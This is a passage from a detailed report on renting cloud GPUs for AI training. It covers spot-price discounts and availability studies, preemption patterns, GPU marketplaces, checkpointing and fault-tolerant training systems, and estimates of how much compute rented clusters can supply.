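| Amazon | $65.96 | $20.24 | 69% | $2.53 |
| Google | $101.62 | $23.78 | 77% | $2.97 |

These discounts are large partly because hyperscalers charge so much on demand. In October 2025 SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour, so a customer could get a guaranteed GPU that way for less than an interruptible one from Amazon.

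*SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that spot prices for the same machine were up to five times as high in one region as in another, and changed by a factor of up to 1.7 within 12 days. In the Google zone where H100s were most reliably available, the spot price was close to the on-demand price.

By spring 2026 the spot discount on the newest chips had shrunk or disappeared. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were "fighting to pay" $14 per GPU-hour for spot B200s at AWS. That is about 40 percent more than the $9.86 Lambda charged for reserved B200s in October 2026, even though AWS could take back the spot machines with two minutes' notice.

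### Availability

Spot GPUs can be cheap, but they are not always available. Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ShuntServe*, monitored spot GPUs in AWS's Oregon region for six days in March 2026. Enough H100s to run Llama 3 405B were available 28.64 percent of the time, and they never managed to get a B200. Less powerful GPUs, such as the A10G and L4, were often available when the H100s were not, but those two have 24 gigabytes of memory each, compared with the H100's 80, so they are poor substitutes for training a large model.

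The test took place during the shortage, when on-demand machines were also selling out. Spot capacity is what other customers leave unused, so it tends to disappear when demand rises, and spot customers then can't predict how long they will wait for GPUs. A team that asked for H100s at a random moment that week would have had roughly a three in ten chance of getting them immediately, and a team that wanted B200s would have got none.

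Google's cloud had better results, though they varied greatly by location. Li and colleagues requested 16 machines with one H100 each in 13 zones, every ten minutes for two weeks, at a cost of about $9,000. Some zones nearly always had the machines, while others hardly ever did. One zone in the eastern United States had them at night but not during the day. A zone in Southeast Asia had plenty for the first half of an availability trace and none for the second.

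No single zone was both cheap and dependable, but the zones rarely ran out of capacity at the same time. Across six regions, at least one had capacity about 99 percent of the time. A customer who can move between regions therefore waits much less, but has to pay to move the data. Li and colleagues estimate that transferring 500 gigabytes of checkpoints costs about $10 from the United States to Europe and $40 from Asia to the United States. Such a job uses only 16 GPUs, in separate machines, so the results don't show that a customer could get hundreds of GPUs on one fast network.

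### How long spot machines last

Li and colleagues also measured how long a 16-GPU job would run before losing any of its machines, which would stop ordinary training. The median ranged from under one hour in a Belgian zone to more than 20 hours in an Indian one. Restarting a job took about six minutes, which is roughly a tenth or more of a run that lasts under an hour but only about 0.5% of a 20-hour run.

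Preemptions came in bursts. In one zone in the central United States, 90 percent of them fell within 85 hours of a 15-day period. Machines that had already lasted a long time tended to last longer. A customer whose new machine survives the first few hours can therefore expect it to last longer than the median.

Providers also tend to take back several spot machines at around the same time. In *Ding-Dong Ditch*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) ran groups of ten spot machines on AWS and Azure in six one-day experiments between December 2024 and March 2026. They recorded 2,635 preemptions across many types of machine. In 92.9 percent of cases, the provider preempted another machine of the same type in the same zone within three minutes. This is probably because all machines of one type in a zone come from a shared pool, and the provider takes back many at once when the pool runs short.

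If 16 machines each had an independent 5 percent chance of preemption per hour, all 16 would survive the hour only 44 percent of the time. In practice, preemptions cluster by zone. Thorpe and colleagues tried to keep 64 GPU machines running on AWS for a day and recorded preemptions at 127 separate moments. At 120 of those, every machine lost was in the same zone. A group in one zone should therefore survive the hour intact more often than 44 percent of the time, but if it loses one machine, it may lose most of them. Spreading machines across zones helps software that can keep training after losing a few.

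Kim and colleagues' method also shows how existing customers fare compared with new ones. The researchers sent a spot request every three minutes for each machine they were already running, and cancelled it as soon as the provider accepted it, before any charge for running began. In 22 percent of the checks on AWS, they had more machines running than they could have obtained with new requests. They could have obtained more than they had running in under 1 percent. So when capacity gets tight, new requests tend to fail before existing customers lose machines, which gives customers a reason to keep spot machines they aren't using.

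### San Francisco Compute

San Francisco Compute is a marketplace for GPU clusters. It became known for running an order book, the system stock exchanges use to match buyers and sellers. A buyer specifies the number of GPUs, the start and end times, and the highest price they will pay. The market fills the order if sellers have offered that capacity for that period at or below that price. A buyer who finishes early or has bought too much can offer the unused time for sale.

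Matching buyers with sellers is harder for GPU time than for shares, which are interchangeable. A buyer who needs 64 GPUs next week can't use 64 tonight, and can't use 32 in each of two cities, because the training run needs one fast network. An order can therefore go unfilled even when sellers are offering far more GPU-hours than the buyer wants. These markets work best when many owners have spare capacity, which was more common in 2025 than in 2026.

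A block bought this way is a fixed-term reservation, so the seller can't reclaim it for a higher bidder, as a cloud company can with a spot machine. The main risk for the buyer is that the data centre doesn't deliver. San Francisco Compute, whose customers range from small startups to Nvidia, vets data centres before renting out their capacity, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Its technology chief, Eric Park, inspects sites in person, and one promising data centre in rural America turned out to be servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop. The article also describes startups so desperate for GPUs that they signed with providers that had poor security or weak infrastructure.

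### Vast.ai

Vast.ai is a peer-to-peer marketplace where owners of GPUs, from individuals to data centres, list their machines and set their prices. Renters choose from the listings by GPU type, location, price and the owner's record of reliability. In 2025 they could rent at a fixed price, or bid for an interruptible rental that paused if someone else offered more. Amazon had dropped the same bidding rule in 2017.

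Kong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions*, treat GPUs on such marketplaces as spot capacity because owners join and leave. They recorded the price and number of A100s, the generation before the H100, on Vast.ai every 30 minutes for ten days. The median price was about 60 percent of the 90th-percentile price, so a renter who could wait or shop around would save a lot. More GPUs were available during the day than at night. These counts were worldwide, and the number suitable for training in any one region was often small.

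The connection between machines is the biggest limitation for training. Kong and colleagues calculated how two machines on a 100-megabit internet link would handle Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, assuming they used LoRA, which adapts an existing model by training a small set of extra parameters. The machines would exchange only about 17 megabytes per update, which takes 1.35 seconds and is acceptable next to about ten seconds of calculation. But sending a full checkpoint to a replacement machine would take up to 19 minutes, compared with less than a second on a data-centre network. Peer-to-peer rental therefore suits adapting small models, or jobs that fit on one machine, much better than training a large model from scratch.

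Quality depends on the owner. A reliability record helps renters judge machines with a long history, but they have little information about new ones.

### Subletting

Some renters resold GPU capacity during a shortage. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2026 that it had heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts, but it gave no names or numbers, so how common this was is unclear. The Wall Street Journal article also reported that some companies had signed contracts for more compute than they needed, as a precaution, and that some startups had to resell the excess when demand for their products fell short of forecasts.

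Subletting puts idle GPUs to use and gives small customers access to clusters whose owners want long contracts. The subtenant takes on extra risk, because the original renter might stop paying the provider or might not have permission to sublet. The subtenant may also have nobody to call when a server fails, if the provider deals only with the original renter.

Some venture-capital firms reserve clusters and rent the time to startups they have invested in, or guarantee the startups' payments to a provider. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, opened such a cluster in July 2026, after one of its startups looked for 120 GPUs for a two-month run in 2025 and couldn't find a suitable contract. The run would have used about 173,000 GPU-hours, almost the same as 512 GPUs for two weeks. AWS's rules would have allowed a booking of 120 GPUs for two months, which would have cost about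 $680,000 at the rate in AWS's March 2025 example.

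## Training on GPUs that can be taken back

A 70 percent spot discount rarely cuts the cost of a training run by 70 percent, because each time the provider takes back a machine, the customer loses work and pays to repeat it.

Losing one machine usually stops the whole run, because every update needs all the GPUs. The other machines wait for its data until their connections time out. The lost machine may also have held layers of the model that no other machine in its group had. Ordinary training software can't continue with the remaining machines, so it has to shut down, connect a full set and start again. While a 16-machine job waits for one replacement, for example, the customer pays for 15 idle machines.

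Checkpoints limit the work lost when a provider takes back a server, because the run restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats only what came after it. A checkpoint contains the model's parameters and the optimiser state, a few extra numbers per parameter that the training method uses to set the size of each change. *Varuna* (Athlur, Saran and colleagues, 2021) puts the two together at up to 16 bytes per parameter, which would be about 6.5 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 3 405B. *Argus* (Chakravertty and Ravvan, 2026) gives the example of 16 spot servers with 128 A100s in total that save once an hour, at about $12 per server-hour. If the provider takes back one server just before a save, the customer loses about $190 of computing, while the save would have cost cents.

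### How often to save

A run loses time in three ways:

share of time lost ≈ (time to save ÷ interval) + (interval ÷ (2 × time between losses)) + (time to restart ÷ time between losses)

The middle term has a 2 in it because a loss falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Longer intervals reduce the time spent saving but increase the work that has to be repeated. The total is lowest when those two are equal, which gives the Young/Daly rule, named after John Young, who derived it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006:

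best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between losses)

Suppose a job takes two minutes to save and five to restart, and loses a machine every four hours. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × 240), or about 31 minutes, and the job loses 15 percent of its time. If spot GPUs cost 30 percent of the on-demand price, each hour of useful work costs 30 ÷ 0.85, or about 35 percent of that price.

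With ten times as many machines, each as likely to disappear as before, a loss comes every 24 minutes:

| | Loss every 4 hours | Loss every 24 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between saves | 31 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time spent saving | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| Time spent repeating work | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| Time spent restarting | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Total lost | 15% | 62% |
| Cost of useful work, relative to on-demand | 35% | 78% |

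The rule is only rough for the larger job because it treats the three losses as small and adds them up, although a run can't save and restart at the same time. A fuller calculation, which assumes that GPUs are lost at random times, including during saves and restarts, gives almost the same loss for the smaller job (14 percent) but 48 percent for the larger one. At 48 percent, useful work would cost about 57 percent of the on-demand price.

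Both calculations leave out the wait for replacement machines and assume that providers take back each machine independently. Providers often take back several at once, so a large job is interrupted less often than the tenfold increase suggests but loses more machines each time. Four hours between losses is a plausible starting point because it falls within the range that Li and colleagues measured for 16-GPU jobs.

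Real losses can be even higher. Thorpe and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 64 spot machines at AWS, each with one V100, a GPU from 2017. Their software copied each checkpoint to ordinary memory and sent it to storage in the background, so saving barely delayed training. The job still spent 77 percent of its time restarting or repeating work. Preemptions often interrupted the transfer of a checkpoint to storage, so the job had to resume from an earlier one.

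### Saving only after a warning

Since Amazon gives two minutes' notice before taking a machine back, a customer could skip regular checkpoints and save only when the warning arrives. Chakravertty and Ravvan tested this on a small artificial training job, which a script interrupted at random. When interruptions came every two minutes on average, saving on the warning wasted 169 seconds of computing per run, compared with 202 seconds with no protection and only four seconds with saving at fixed intervals. Saving on the warning did little good because the next interruption often came soon after it.

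They also tried saving and moving the job ahead of an expected interruption. This wasted no computing, but the software moved the job so often that only one run in five finished. In a separate test with a much shorter lead time, the method did slightly better than saving at fixed intervals. The exact figures won't carry over to large models, which can take minutes to save, because the test job's checkpoints were almost instant.

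Thorpe and colleagues considered using the warning before a preemption to copy the machine's work to a spare one. They rejected the idea because the 30 seconds that Google and Microsoft allow may be too short for a large model, and because the customer would need spare machines, which the provider might also take back. In their tests, they could always get fewer new machines after a preemption than they had lost.

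### Varuna: restarting with a new layout

Three research systems from before 2025 tried to make training on spot GPUs practical, all using V100s. Each put successive layers of the model on different machines to form a pipeline, and ran several identical pipelines on different parts of the data.

Varuna, from Microsoft Research India, still restarts after a loss, but it doesn't need to replace the missing machines first. A manager program on a separate machine detects when a GPU stops reporting. A simulator estimates the speed of different layouts for the remaining GPUs, to within about 5 percent of the measured speed, and the job restarts with the fastest one. For a model of 2.5 billion parameters, the best layout for 36 GPUs was six pipelines of six GPUs, while for 100 GPUs it was 11 pipelines of nine. Varuna saves each layer separately so that it can regroup the layers for a new layout.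 It also keeps the total batch size fixed by having each GPU process more data when there are fewer GPUs, so the number of machines doesn't change what the model learns.

Athlur and colleagues ran it on up to 300 spot GPUs at Microsoft Azure, over an ordinary 10-gigabit network. In a 60-hour test with the 2.5-billion-parameter model, total speed varied fivefold as machines were added and taken back, but speed per GPU varied by only about 15 percent. The model matched the quality Nvidia had reported for one of the same size.

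The spot machines cost a fifth to a quarter as much as dedicated ones. For a model of 8.3 billion parameters, Varuna on spot machines was 17 percent faster per GPU than Megatron, Nvidia's training software, on dedicated servers with fast connections. Athlur and colleagues therefore calculated that Varuna gave 5.85 times as much training per dollar. Some of that gain came from better software, since Varuna was 48 percent faster than Megatron on the dedicated servers. Moving the same software from dedicated to spot machines would give about four times as much training per dollar, before counting time lost to preemptions.

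Varuna's weakness is that it has to go back to a checkpoint whenever it loses a machine. Thorpe and colleagues, who built a rival system, trained BERT, an older language model, with both. Varuna was 2.5 times slower when the provider took back 10 percent of the machines each hour, and it hung when the provider took back 33 percent.

### Bamboo: a spare copy of the neighbour's work

Bamboo keeps training through most machine losses without going back to a checkpoint. Each machine holds a copy of the next machine's layers as well as its own. Machines in a pipeline often have short gaps while they wait for data, and Bamboo uses these to run the neighbour's forward pass, the half of the calculation that produces predictions. It stores the results in ordinary memory to save space on the GPU. If the neighbour disappears, the machine already has most of what it needs to take over, and only then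 runs the backward pass, the half that produces the gradients.

This fails if two neighbouring machines disappear together. Machines that disappear together are usually in the same zone, so Bamboo puts neighbours in different zones, which slows training by less than 5 percent. When it has lost too many machines, it pauses to rearrange the pipelines. It still saves occasional checkpoints for the worst cases.

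Thorpe and colleagues recorded preemptions on AWS for a day and replayed parts of the record while training six models, the largest of them GPT-2. A spot V100 cost $0.918 an hour, against $3.06 on demand. With 10 percent of machines lost each hour, their system, Bamboo, trained about 15 percent more slowly than an on-demand cluster but did 1.95 times as much training per dollar. The paper also gives savings of 2.4 and 3.6 times, but its table of results supports an average of about two. GPT-2 training made progress 84 percent of the time with Bamboo, compared with 23 percent with checkpoints alone.

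Bamboo's protection requires about 1.5 times as many machines, to have enough memory for the copies, and added about 20 percent to the time for each BERT update. ResNet, an image model, trained on an average of fewer than 26 machines out of the 48 requested. When the provider took back a third of the machines each hour, GPT-2 training was only about 15 percent cheaper per unit of work than on four-GPU on-demand servers, and a translation model cost more to train than it would have on demand. Bamboo also can't split the calculations within a single layer across GPUs, as Meta did for Llama 3.

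### Parcae: planning for the next loss

Longer pipelines can be faster, but losing one machine disables its whole pipeline. *Parcae* (Duan, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six machines. Two pipelines of three machines process 100 samples per second, and three pipelines of two process 90. After one machine is lost, the first layout drops to 50 and the second to 60, so a customer who expects a loss soon would do better with the second.

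Parcae makes this choice automatically. About once a minute, it uses recent changes in the number of machines to forecast how many will be available over the next several minutes. It can't predict which machines it will lose, so it samples many possible combinations of losses and picks the layout with the highest expected speed. When a preemption warning arrives, it repairs the pipelines in the seconds that remain. If two pipelines have each lost a machine, it can often move a machine from one to fill the gap in the other, which is quick when that machine already holds the right layers. A few cheap machines without GPUs keep a current copy of the model in memory, in case every machine with a particular layer is taken back.

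Duan and colleagues recorded spot availability at AWS for 12 hours and replayed four one-hour stretches on 32 on-demand V100s. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, the cost per million tokens (word fragments) of training text was:

| Average machines available, of 32 | Preemption events in the hour | On-demand | Varuna | Bamboo | Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 9 | $2.39 | $9.35 | $2.07 | $0.94 |
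| 30 | 6 | $2.39 | $1.81 | $1.74 | $0.80 |
| 17 | 8 | $2.39 | $3.81 | $7.28 | $0.67 |
| 15 | 3 | $2.39 | No progress | No progress | $0.49 |

Spot training with the older systems could cost several times as much as paying the on-demand price. Parcae was cheaper in every case, cutting costs by a factor of 2.3 to 4.8 across the five models in the study. Over one stretch, it trained GPT-2 about 13 percent more slowly than a version given future GPU availability in advance.

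These tests were short and small, and each machine had one GPU. Duan and colleagues couldn't record useful data for four-GPU spot machines because AWS rarely had any available. When they simulated such machines, training was slower and more expensive, since a single preemption could break four pipelines at once. An H100 server usually has eight GPUs, so the problem would presumably be worse with current hardware.

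### Faster recovery since 2025

Newer systems try to avoid the slowest steps of a restart. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) describes AutoHet, which can combine different types of spot GPU in one job. When the set of machines changes, AutoHet rebuilds the model layer by layer from the machines still running and fetches only the missing pieces from cloud storage, because machines in a cluster can usually send data to each other about ten times as fast as they can fetch it from storage.

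*ElasWave* (2025) presents a system that moves work off lost machines while the job keeps running. In its developers' tests, it trained up to 1.6 times as fast as TorchFT, an existing tool for surviving failures, and restored communication between machines up to 82 times as fast as a full rebuild. The system is still preliminary, and its developers have not tested it at very large scale.

Much of this work also helps on clusters that no provider will take back, because hardware fails too. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 percent of its time on effective training. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, achieved this by finding faulty machines quickly and making recovery routine.

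Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARe* that restarts can take up most of the training time on more than 100,000 GPUs. Their method, like Bamboo's, has several groups of machines process the same data so that the others can cover for one that fails. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, it shortened training by 40 to 50 percent compared with ordinary duplication. But it requires two to three times as much computation, which would use up much of the discount at a spot price of 30 percent of on-demand.

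### Moving a job between regions

A customer whose job fits on one machine can also avoid the problem by moving it to wherever spot GPUs are available. SkyNomad, a system built by Li and colleagues, does this across cloud regions. It regularly checks each region by requesting machines, estimates how long they would last, and accounts for the cost of moving the checkpoint. If no region is worth the price, it waits. When the deadline gets close, it switches to on-demand machines.

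In one test, SkyNomad lost its machine in Oregon after 5.6 hours. It estimated that a machine in Ohio, at $1.81 an hour, would last four hours. Moving the data cost $2, or $0.50 an hour over that time, which brought the total to $2.31 an hour. This was less than the value SkyNomad calculated for an hour of progress given the time left, about $2.50, so it moved the job.

Li and colleagues ran three fine-tuning jobs (further training to adapt an existing model) on AWS, using models of 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each job needed about 30 hours of computing, and all three finished within their 45-hour deadline. They cost 10 to 55 percent less than the best system that stayed in one region, even though a customer wouldn't know in advance which region would be best.

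The savings from spot capacity depend on how long the customer can wait. In a simulated 100-hour job with no time to spare, every system had to use on-demand machines throughout, which cost $4,000 to $5,000. With 200 hours to finish the job, SkyNomad cut the cost to $420.

### Training across distant sites

A job that needs many machines could also spread them over several regions if the machines rarely had to exchange data. Losing a region would then slow the run without stopping it. *Distributed Deep Learning Using Volunteer Computing-Like Paradigm* (Atre, Jha and Rao, 2021) describes an early version of this approach, built on software for volunteer computing, in which people donate time on their home computers. A server sends each machine a copy of the model and a portion of the data. The machine trains on its portion and returns its new parameters, which the server merges into the main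 copy. If a machine doesn't return them in time, the server gives its portion to another.

Atre and colleagues put the saving from preemptible cloud machines at 70 to 90 percent, the same as the discount on the machines. Training this way can take more computing, because some machines work from an outdated copy of the model. Atre and colleagues note that earlier methods of this type trained more slowly and produced less accurate models than synchronised ones.

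Newer methods handle this better. If spot machines in distant regions were 70 percent cheaper than on-demand ones and could match the 63 percent efficiency that Pluralis Research reached over the internet, useful work would cost a little under half the on-demand price. But the largest runs of this kind have been far smaller than the runs that train frontier models.

### Models trained on spot capacity

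Vicuna, a chatbot that the research group LMSYS made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA, is a well-known example. The SkyPilot project, whose open-source tool managed the spot machines, reported that the training cost $300. Its instructions for repeating the work with Llama 2 list a cost of $1,000 without spot machines, though the project has an interest in advertising the saving. The gap is as large as a typical spot discount, so interruptions can't have added much to the bill.

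Marin 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters from a project at Stanford, is a much larger case. According to Marin, the run began on four preemptible slices of Google's TPUs, each with 256 chips on its own fast network. The finished model trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token.

Google's *Stanford's Marin foundation model* explains how the project's software joins several slices into one system, adds more when they become available, and keeps the job running if Google takes one back. This is easier with slices than with hundreds of separate machines, because the run has only a few large units to lose.

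Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) credits a single researcher with keeping the run going all summer, "juggling preemptible slices" while mostly working on other projects. The post also praises the stability of TPUs, but Google sells them, so it isn't impartial. Marin says its earlier model, with 8 billion parameters, started on two reserved TPU slices instead of preemptible ones.

### Which jobs suit spot capacity

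Spot machines work well for fine-tuning jobs that fit on one server, because such jobs are less likely to be interrupted than jobs spread across many servers, and an interruption leaves no other servers waiting. They also work well for experiments that compare many small training runs, since a preemption interrupts only one run.

Generating data suits these GPUs even better. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training widely used to improve reasoning, the model answers many problems, and training then adjusts its parameters according to how good the answers were. Producing the answers took up to 73 percent of the time in *RLBoost*'s tests, and the machines doing it don't need to communicate with each other.

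RLBoost therefore keeps the training on reserved GPUs and sends much of the answer generation to spot machines with two H100s each. If the provider takes one back, another machine continues its half-finished answers from the last token. On models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, this raised training speed by 51 to 97 percent and training per dollar by 28 to 49 percent. When the extra work ran on rented reserved GPUs instead, it cost 45 to 75 percent more per token.

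The tests replayed two-hour records of spot availability and used at most two reserved servers. The saving is based on an assumed on-demand price of about $10.50 per GPU-hour, so it would be smaller for a customer who pays less under a contract.

RLBoost keeps training on reserved GPUs because its developers considered training on preemptible machines "inefficient and unstable". A large run needs many servers in one place at the same time, and spot capacity often can't supply them. Even when it can, each added server raises the risk of an interruption. A run that loses 60 percent of its time takes about two and a half times as long to finish, so a developer who starts sooner on spot machines could easily finish later than one who waits for a reservation.

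Large customers also have cheaper options than on-demand rental. At the late-2025 prices given earlier, an H100 cost $2.53 an hour as spot capacity at Amazon and $1.70 on a one-year contract. If the spot job lost 15 percent of its time and the contract job lost 3 percent, as ByteDance's did, an hour of useful work would have cost $2.98 on spot and $1.75 on contract. The spot customer would have paid 70 percent more for GPUs that Amazon could take back.

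## How large a cluster can be rented, and what it can train

The size of a training run depends on how many GPUs a customer can get on one fast network, how fast each GPU is, and how long the customer can keep them. Booking rules limit how many GPUs a customer can rent and for how long. The GPUs and the connections between them have changed far more since 2010 than the rules have.

### Servers for rent since 2010

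Amazon began renting out GPU servers in 2010. Each server had two Nvidia Tesla M2050 GPUs, each with three gigabytes of memory, and a 10-gigabit network connection. An account could run eight servers (16 GPUs) by default. According to AWS's *New EC2 Instance Type*, the company set this cap to learn what customers needed, and gave more servers to those who asked. Some customers were already running clusters of more than 128 similar servers without GPUs.

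An M2050 GPU could perform about a trillion 32-bit operations per second (one teraFLOPS). The world's fastest supercomputer at the time, Tianhe-1A, had 7,168 of them, according to All Things Distributed, while an Amazon customer could rent 16 by default. But AI researchers needed very few. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, trained for less than a week on two gaming GPUs, and a single Amazon server had two chips of the same generation. This fits Epoch AI's remark that frontier models once required only small amounts of rented compute.

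Amazon took six years to offer a better GPU server for scientific computing, introducing one in 2016 with eight Nvidia K80s (two GPUs each) and a 20-gigabit network connection. Feldman (2016) pointed out that Nvidia already had a newer chip, the P100, with a fast 16-bit mode for deep learning, and suggested that Amazon chose the K80 because it gave more computing for the money. Microsoft's K80 servers were still open only to preview customers.

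The delay was much shorter for the next generation. In October 2017 Amazon began renting out servers with a 25-gigabit connection and eight V100s, Nvidia's latest GPU at the time, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P3 is now available in Amazon Web Services China (Beijing)* (2017). AWSInsider's *AWS P3 GPU Instances* (2017) gives the V100's speed as 15.7 teraFLOPS in 32-bit calculations and 125 in mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for most of the work. Eight V100s reached 1,000 teraFLOPS in mixed precision, about 14 times as much as the K80 server. In December 2018 Amazon added a version with twice the GPU memory and a 100-gigabit connection, according to AWS's *EC2 P3dn GPU Instances with 100 Gbps Networking & Local NVMe Storage*.

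| Year | GPU | GPUs per server | Network per server (gigabits per second) | Peak speed per server (teraFLOPS) | Cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | M2050 | 2 | 10 | 2 (32-bit) | 16 GPUs by default at Amazon, more on request |
| 2016 | K80 | 16 | 20 | 70 (32-bit) | Three Amazon regions only at launch |
| 2017 | V100 | 8 | 25 | 1,000 | Up to 300 spot GPUs at Microsoft in Varuna's tests |
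| 2018 | V100, 32 GB | 8 | 100 | 1,000 | Two Amazon regions at launch |
| 2020 | A100 | 8 | 400 at Amazon | 2,500 | About 25,000 at Microsoft, for GPT-4 |
| 2023 | H100 | 8 | 3,200 | 7,900 | Commonly 256 to 2,048 at neoclouds in 2024 |
| 2025 | Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 | 3,200 to 6,400 | About 18,000 | 2,048 for Arcee's Trinity Large; tens of thousands on long contracts |

The years are when cloud companies first offered each server, and the speeds from 2017 onward are for 16-bit numbers. The cluster sizes aren't strictly comparable, because they include default limits, standard products and clusters that a provider built for one customer.

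For most of the 2010s, the network limited renters more than the chips did. Between 2010 and 2017, the peak 32-bit speed of an Amazon GPU server rose about 60-fold, while its network connection became only 2.5 times as fast. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has three gigabytes of gradients at 16 bits each, which take about a second to send over a 25-gigabit-per-second connection. If the GPUs need about a second to calculate each update, they spend about half their time waiting. A customer in 2017 could therefore use one server well but gained much less from adding another.

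Between 2017 and 2023, the network connection to each server became 128 times as fast, while the server's peak computing speed became about eight times as fast. The same three gigabytes take less than a hundredth of a second to leave an H100 server. The faster network made it worthwhile to rent hundreds or thousands of GPUs for one model.

### From GPUs to FLOP

Epoch AI supports its estimate of near-zero lead times with a calculation of what a typical rented cluster can train. It takes 1,000 H100s, rounds the speed of each to 10^15 FLOP per second, and assumes that they run for two months at 30 percent utilisation:

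1,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 1.44 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI rounds the resulting compute to 10^24 FLOP and calls it the same order of magnitude as the training of DeepSeek-V3. Its later estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, an updated version, is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same 1,000 GPUs more than five months. Training runs of the same order of magnitude can therefore differ by several months or several thousand GPUs.

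At the same utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the calculation for 10^26 FLOP is:

10^26 ÷ (1.07 × 10^18) ≈ 93 million H100-hours

93 million ÷ (90 days × 24 hours) ≈ 43,000 H100s

A developer who reaches 40 percent utilisation, as Meta roughly did with Llama 3.1, needs about 32,000 H100s. Running for longer also reduces the number, but if nine months is the longest run that makes sense, a developer at 30 percent utilisation still needs more than 14,000. Developers have already made much of the possible increase in run length. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

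Blackwell GPUs reduce the number further. A B200 or B300 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 2,250 teraFLOPS, a little over twice that of an H100, so performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 19,000 of them.

The following table applies the same method to bookings under the terms available in 2026, using H100s unless the row names another chip:

| Booking | GPU-hours | FLOP at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
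| One server with eight GPUs, 30 days | 5,760 | 6 × 10^21 |
| One Amazon Capacity Block, 512 GPUs, 14 days | 172,000 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Google calendar booking, 640 GPUs, 90 days | 1.4 million | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| One Amazon Capacity Block, 512 GPUs, 182 days | 2.2 million | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Together AI reservation, 4,000 GPUs, 180 days | 17 million | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Long-term contract, 24,000 Blackwell GPUs, first 90 days | 52 million | 1.3 × 10^26 |

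These amounts are upper limits, because a real run loses some time to failures and the developer usually spends part of the booking on tests before the main run. Four Amazon blocks held at once for 182 days would provide almost 10^25 FLOP, though they might not be in one cluster.

A booking on published terms can therefore supply enough compute to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, as Epoch AI argued in 2025. The largest bookings that neoclouds advertise would supply nearly as much compute as GPT-4's training used, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP requires a negotiated contract, and on H100s it would take about 21 times as many GPUs as Amazon lets one organisation book through Capacity Blocks.

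### Models trained on rented GPUs

GPT-4 is the largest well-documented case of training on rented GPUs before 2025. Epoch AI lists it as a possible exception to the rule that developers buy their GPUs once they need tens of thousands, because OpenAI trained it on 25,000 A100s at Microsoft Azure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, that put the run at 90 to 100 days on about the same number of A100s.

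These figures agree with the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An A100 has a peak 16-bit speed of 312 teraFLOPS, so 25,000 of them at full speed could have performed 6.1 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Utilisation would have been 31 to 35 percent, which is normal for a large run. At 30 percent utilisation, about 9,000 H100s could do the same work in 90 days.

Few customers could have rented such a cluster in 2022. GPT-4 is evidence that a developer could reach the frontier without owning the hardware. But Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and built computing capacity for it, so GPT-4 is weak evidence of what a company without such a partner could get.

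Other rented runs before 2025 were much smaller. In 2018 the teaching and research group fast.ai set a speed record by training ResNet-50, an image model, on a million pictures for $40 using Amazon's V100 servers. AWS cites this run in its announcement. Fine-tuning Vicuna in 2023 took a day on one server with eight A100s.

By 2025 developers of open models were renting clusters large enough to train models from scratch. Marin 32B, which began training on 1,024 preemptible TPUs, took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Olmo 3's run took at most 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming 30 percent utilisation. The Google booking of 640 GPUs for 90 days would supply as many GPU-hours as Olmo 3's run.

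Arcee, an American startup, has used newer hardware. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models that Arcee trained on clusters managed by Prime Intellect, a GPU rental company. The two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, each used 512 H200s, the most that one Amazon Capacity Block can hold. For both, Arcee kept several copies of the model and spread each copy over a group of GPUs.

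Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 B300s, equivalent to about 4,700 H100s in peak speed. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each word. Arcee divided the experts among the eight GPUs within each server, so the traffic between them stays on the server's fast internal connections. At 30 percent utilisation, the cluster could perform about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. Training the model may have taken much less, since mixture-of-experts models are harder to train at high utilisation.

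Renting the newest chips also caused problems for Arcee. It built its training system on PyTorch 2.10, but early test versions of that software didn't fully support the B300, and later ones ran more slowly on both the B200 and the B300. Its engineers had to search through the versions, halving the range each time, to find one that worked well. They also expected more hardware failures than usual, because theirs was one of the first large runs on B300s, so they designed the software to recover quickly.

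| Model | Released | Chips | Length of run | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 25,000 A100s | 90–100 days | Microsoft |
| Vicuna | 2023 | 8 A100s | About a day | Spot machines, managed with SkyPilot |
| Marin 32B | 2025 | 1,024 TPUs at the start | A summer | Google, preemptible |
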